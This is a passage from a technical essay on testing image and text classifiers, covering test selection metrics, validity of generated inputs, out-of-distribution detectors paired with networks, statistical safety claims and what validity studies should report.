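None of the six purposes requires every input to be likely under the training data, although most automated validators are meant to check this. A developer who only wants to know whether training met its target needs such inputs, but an ordinary held-out test set already supplies them.

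### Accuracy, faults and repair

A tester estimating accuracy needs successes and failures in the proportions that occur in use, while a tester searching for faults should find as many failures as possible. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far these aims conflict by comparing 15 ways of choosing 50 to 200 inputs from a larger set for people to label. The data were handwritten digits, driving photographs, film reviews and Android apps. Some of the data differed from the training data because of noise, attacks, the passage of time, a new source or a different mix of classes.

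One method, distance-based surprise adequacy, selects inputs whose activations suggest that they lie near the boundary between two classes. It found an average of 105 errors on the classification tasks, more than any other method. The four selection sizes average 125 inputs, so the network seemed to be wrong about 84% of the time, and the resulting accuracy estimate was off by 73 percentage points. Random selection gave the best estimates, off by about 2 points, but found only about 16 errors, a figure calculated from the published results.

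The ranking changed again when Zhang and colleagues used the chosen inputs for retraining. The best method for classifiers, which maximises a fine-grained form of neuron coverage, raised accuracy by 4.4 points on average. Distance-based surprise adequacy lowered it by 0.3. That average is negative because accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points on two sets of newer Android apps. Without them, the method's gain would still be only about half that of the best one. The type of shift hardly affected the rankings, so the purpose mattered more. The researchers generated some of the inputs with standard attacks and image corruptions, but they compared ways of choosing inputs, not criteria of validity. Their results therefore show that the aims conflict, but not which generated images are valid.

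The evidence on using unfamiliar inputs for repair is mixed. Berend found that retraining only on unfamiliar errors badly damaged a network, while Vekariya and colleagues retrained on rare images and lost almost no accuracy on the original ones. Berend altered the position, shape and colour of images and reports no check that the labels were still correct, so wrong labels might explain some of the damage. A developer can guard against wrong labels and lost accuracy by having people check the labels before retraining and then measuring accuracy on separate images typical of use.

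### Stated changes and attacks

Robustness tests require changes that preserve the input's original label. If fog makes people read a legible 5 as a 6, relabelling the picture makes it usable for other tests, but it no longer tests whether the network can ignore fog.

*TestifAI* (2026) presents a tool that tests combinations of changes and uses the results for simpler combinations to predict those for more complex ones. One of its experiments covers 1,296 tests across four dimensions of change. As a stand-in for validity, the tool measures how far the altered images are, as a set, from the unaltered ones. But one set of images can be recognisable and another unrecognisable at the same score, so a cut-off on this score can't mark the point where the network should no longer be expected to classify the images correctly. A tester might still want a stand-in, because having two people judge 20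 images from each test would take almost 52,000 judgements. Showing people only the strongest version of each change and a sample of the combinations would take fewer. The sample is needed because two changes that are harmless on their own may together make a digit unrecognisable.

Faint pixel noise is best suited to simulating attacks, and Riccio and Tonella consider generators that alter pixels more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. Some attacks don't need a readable image. If a customer uploads static and the bank's reader enters it as a 5, the bank has a problem even though the static has no correct digit. As with the white-out photograph, the tester should expect the system to reject the input, and should test the whole system, including any checks on the upload before it reaches the reader.

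### A network behind a detector

A neural network has no error value, so Dola and colleagues propose pairing it with a detector. The network answers only the inputs that the detector accepts, and the system returns an error for the rest. Testers would test the network only on in-distribution inputs, test the detector on a broader range, and measure coverage separately for each. Dola and colleagues expect higher coverage to indicate better tests again, as it does for ordinary software, because out-of-distribution inputs would exercise the detector without inflating the network's coverage.

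This division of labour is sensible if the detector is right, but when it wrongly accepts an input, the two sets of tests can miss what the network does next. Suppose a tester checks a house-number reader on familiar house numbers and checks the detector on photographs of animals and vehicles. The second test records how many photographs the detector accepts, but neither test records what the reader does with them. Such wrong acceptances would be fairly common with PixelCNN++, which accepted 10.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs when Dola and colleagues used it as the detector for the house-number data. To see how the network handles these inputs, the tester has to run the detector and the network together on the broader range and check the final output.

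If the detector wrongly rejects an input, the network never runs on it, so the tests can't show whether the network would have answered correctly. The results also go out of date if an engineer later loosens the detector's threshold or replaces the detector, because the network will then receive inputs it was never tested on. For example, PixelCNN++ and SelfOracle gave nearly opposite results on digits with DLFuzz's noise, so a team that switched from one to the other would need to test the network again.

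Even a detector that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly would accept many wrong answers and reject many right ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classifies 93.7% of the original test images and 80.4% of the same images after moderate brightening. With 1,000 images of each kind, a detector that rejected exactly the brightened ones would block 196 wrong answers but also 804 right ones, and would let through 63 wrong answers on the originals. With the strongest brightening, accuracy drops to 37.9%, and the same detector would block 621 wrong answers and 379 right ones.

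Guérin and colleagues therefore want testers to judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones. Their experiments with 27 sets of unfamiliar images showed that very good scores for spotting such images can give a false impression of safety, and that testers can't use these scores to pick the monitor that is best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, uses the same standard. This standard makes testing a monitor more demanding, because the tester needs the correct label of each input as well as its source.

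It can still make sense to reject some inputs that the network gets right. The developers may have no evidence about how the system handles inputs from outside its design domain, and one correct answer could be luck. A tester can accommodate both views by reporting two rates, one for wrong answers that pass the monitor and one for inputs from outside the domain that pass it.

### What a safety argument adds

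A safety argument has to cover the detector's own mistakes. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) compares the detector to the "checker" in a traditional design where one component does the work and another checks it. The checker needs even more rigorous engineering, and the paper argues that the usual performance scores are not enough to establish a safety claim. Larger models are unlikely to remove the need to account for the detector's mistakes, since Li and colleagues found that scaling up the model and its training data did not fix the mismatch between what common detectors measure and whether an input is unfamiliar.

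Bensalem and colleagues also favour a network with a monitor, and they point out that a monitor can make any network safe by rejecting everything. They want a statement of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where the error rate refers to inputs from the operational profile, and ε and δ are small. Their proposed monitor groups past inputs by their internal features and draws a box around each group. It accepts an answer if the new input falls in a box where the network has done well. They describe one guarantee for decisions inside a box and another for how often future inputs will land in a box, but leave combining the two to future work.

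A simple calculation shows what such a claim demands of the test inputs. If a tester draws n independent inputs from the operational profile and sees no failures, the tester can claim an error rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ once

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 inputs with no failures. If 1% of their labels were wrong, even a perfect network would appear to fail on about 30 of them. Images from a search for failures can't be part of this sample, though they can be evidence that the developers looked for particular hazards and dealt with what they found.

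### The cost of the wrong filter

A filter for the wrong criterion can leave a tester worse off than no filter. Let v be the share of valid images before filtering, a the share of valid images that the filter accepts, and b the share of invalid images that it accepts. The share of valid images afterwards is

v·a / (v·a + (1 − v)·b),

which is higher than v only if a is greater than b.

When Riccio and Tonella ran DeepXplore on MNIST, the two viewers agreed about 93 images, of which 75 were valid, so v was 81%. The validator DAIV accepted 10 of the 75 valid images and all 18 invalid ones, so a was 13% and b was 100%. The share of valid images fell from 81% to 36% (10 of the 28 accepted). DAIV also accepted all seven images on which the viewers disagreed, so the tester would have received 35 images, of which both viewers could read only 10.

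Without the filter, 69 of the 93 reported failures were confirmed misreadings of a 5, so a developer would find one in about every 1.3 images. With the filter, at most 10 of 28 would be confirmed, or one in every 2.8 images at best. The number could be as low as 4, because 6 of the 75 valid images had lost their label and DAIV might have accepted all 6. To get 69 confirmed failures with the filter, the tester would have to generate at least about 640 images instead of 93.

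These figures come from one generator and one dataset, and DAIV did almost no harm on Sinvad's digits. A tester can find out which case applies by having people judge samples of both the accepted and the rejected images, since both are needed to estimate a and b.

### What a study should report

Readers with different purposes need different counts, so a single validity rate is not enough. A study should report how many images pass each criterion and each combination of criteria. The count in the DeepXplore example is a range of 4 to 10 only because the published tables don't combine DAIV's results with label preservation. The simplest solution is to publish one row per image with the seed's label, the network's prediction, each person's answer and each validator's score. Readers could then apply their own criteria or change a threshold.

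Studies should also report the denominator of every percentage, and sometimes more than one denominator is useful. For MNIST without regularisation, Merabishvili and colleagues report that people accepted 11 of 25 images, and that each accepted image took 42 seeds. A version that adapts the strength of the regularisation produced 15 accepted images from 161 seeds, or about 11 seeds each. With the best fixed setting, people accepted 20 of 25 images, but each accepted image took more than twice as many seeds as with the adaptive version. A team short of people to judge images might prefer the fixed setting, while a team short of seeds might prefer the adaptive one.

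How researchers treat disagreement between viewers can also change the result. The validity of DeepXplore's MNIST images is 81% if researchers drop the seven disputed images, 75% if they count them as invalid and 82% if they count them as valid. On SVHN, where viewers disagreed about 32 of DeepXplore's 100 images, the same three choices give 76%, 52% and 84%. If a paper reports the individual answers and the exact question, readers can choose how to treat the disputed images themselves.

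A study that uses an automated validator should name the training data, the threshold and any dataset of anomalies used to help set the threshold. Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities' faces as DAIV's anomalies for ImageNet. The faces' scores overlapped substantially with those of the ImageNet photographs, so DAIV had no effective threshold. A reader who knew only that DAIV had accepted all the generated images might take that as evidence that they were valid. A study of operational relevance should describe the conditions of use and give the source of their estimated frequencies, so that a client in a snowier place can replace those frequencies.
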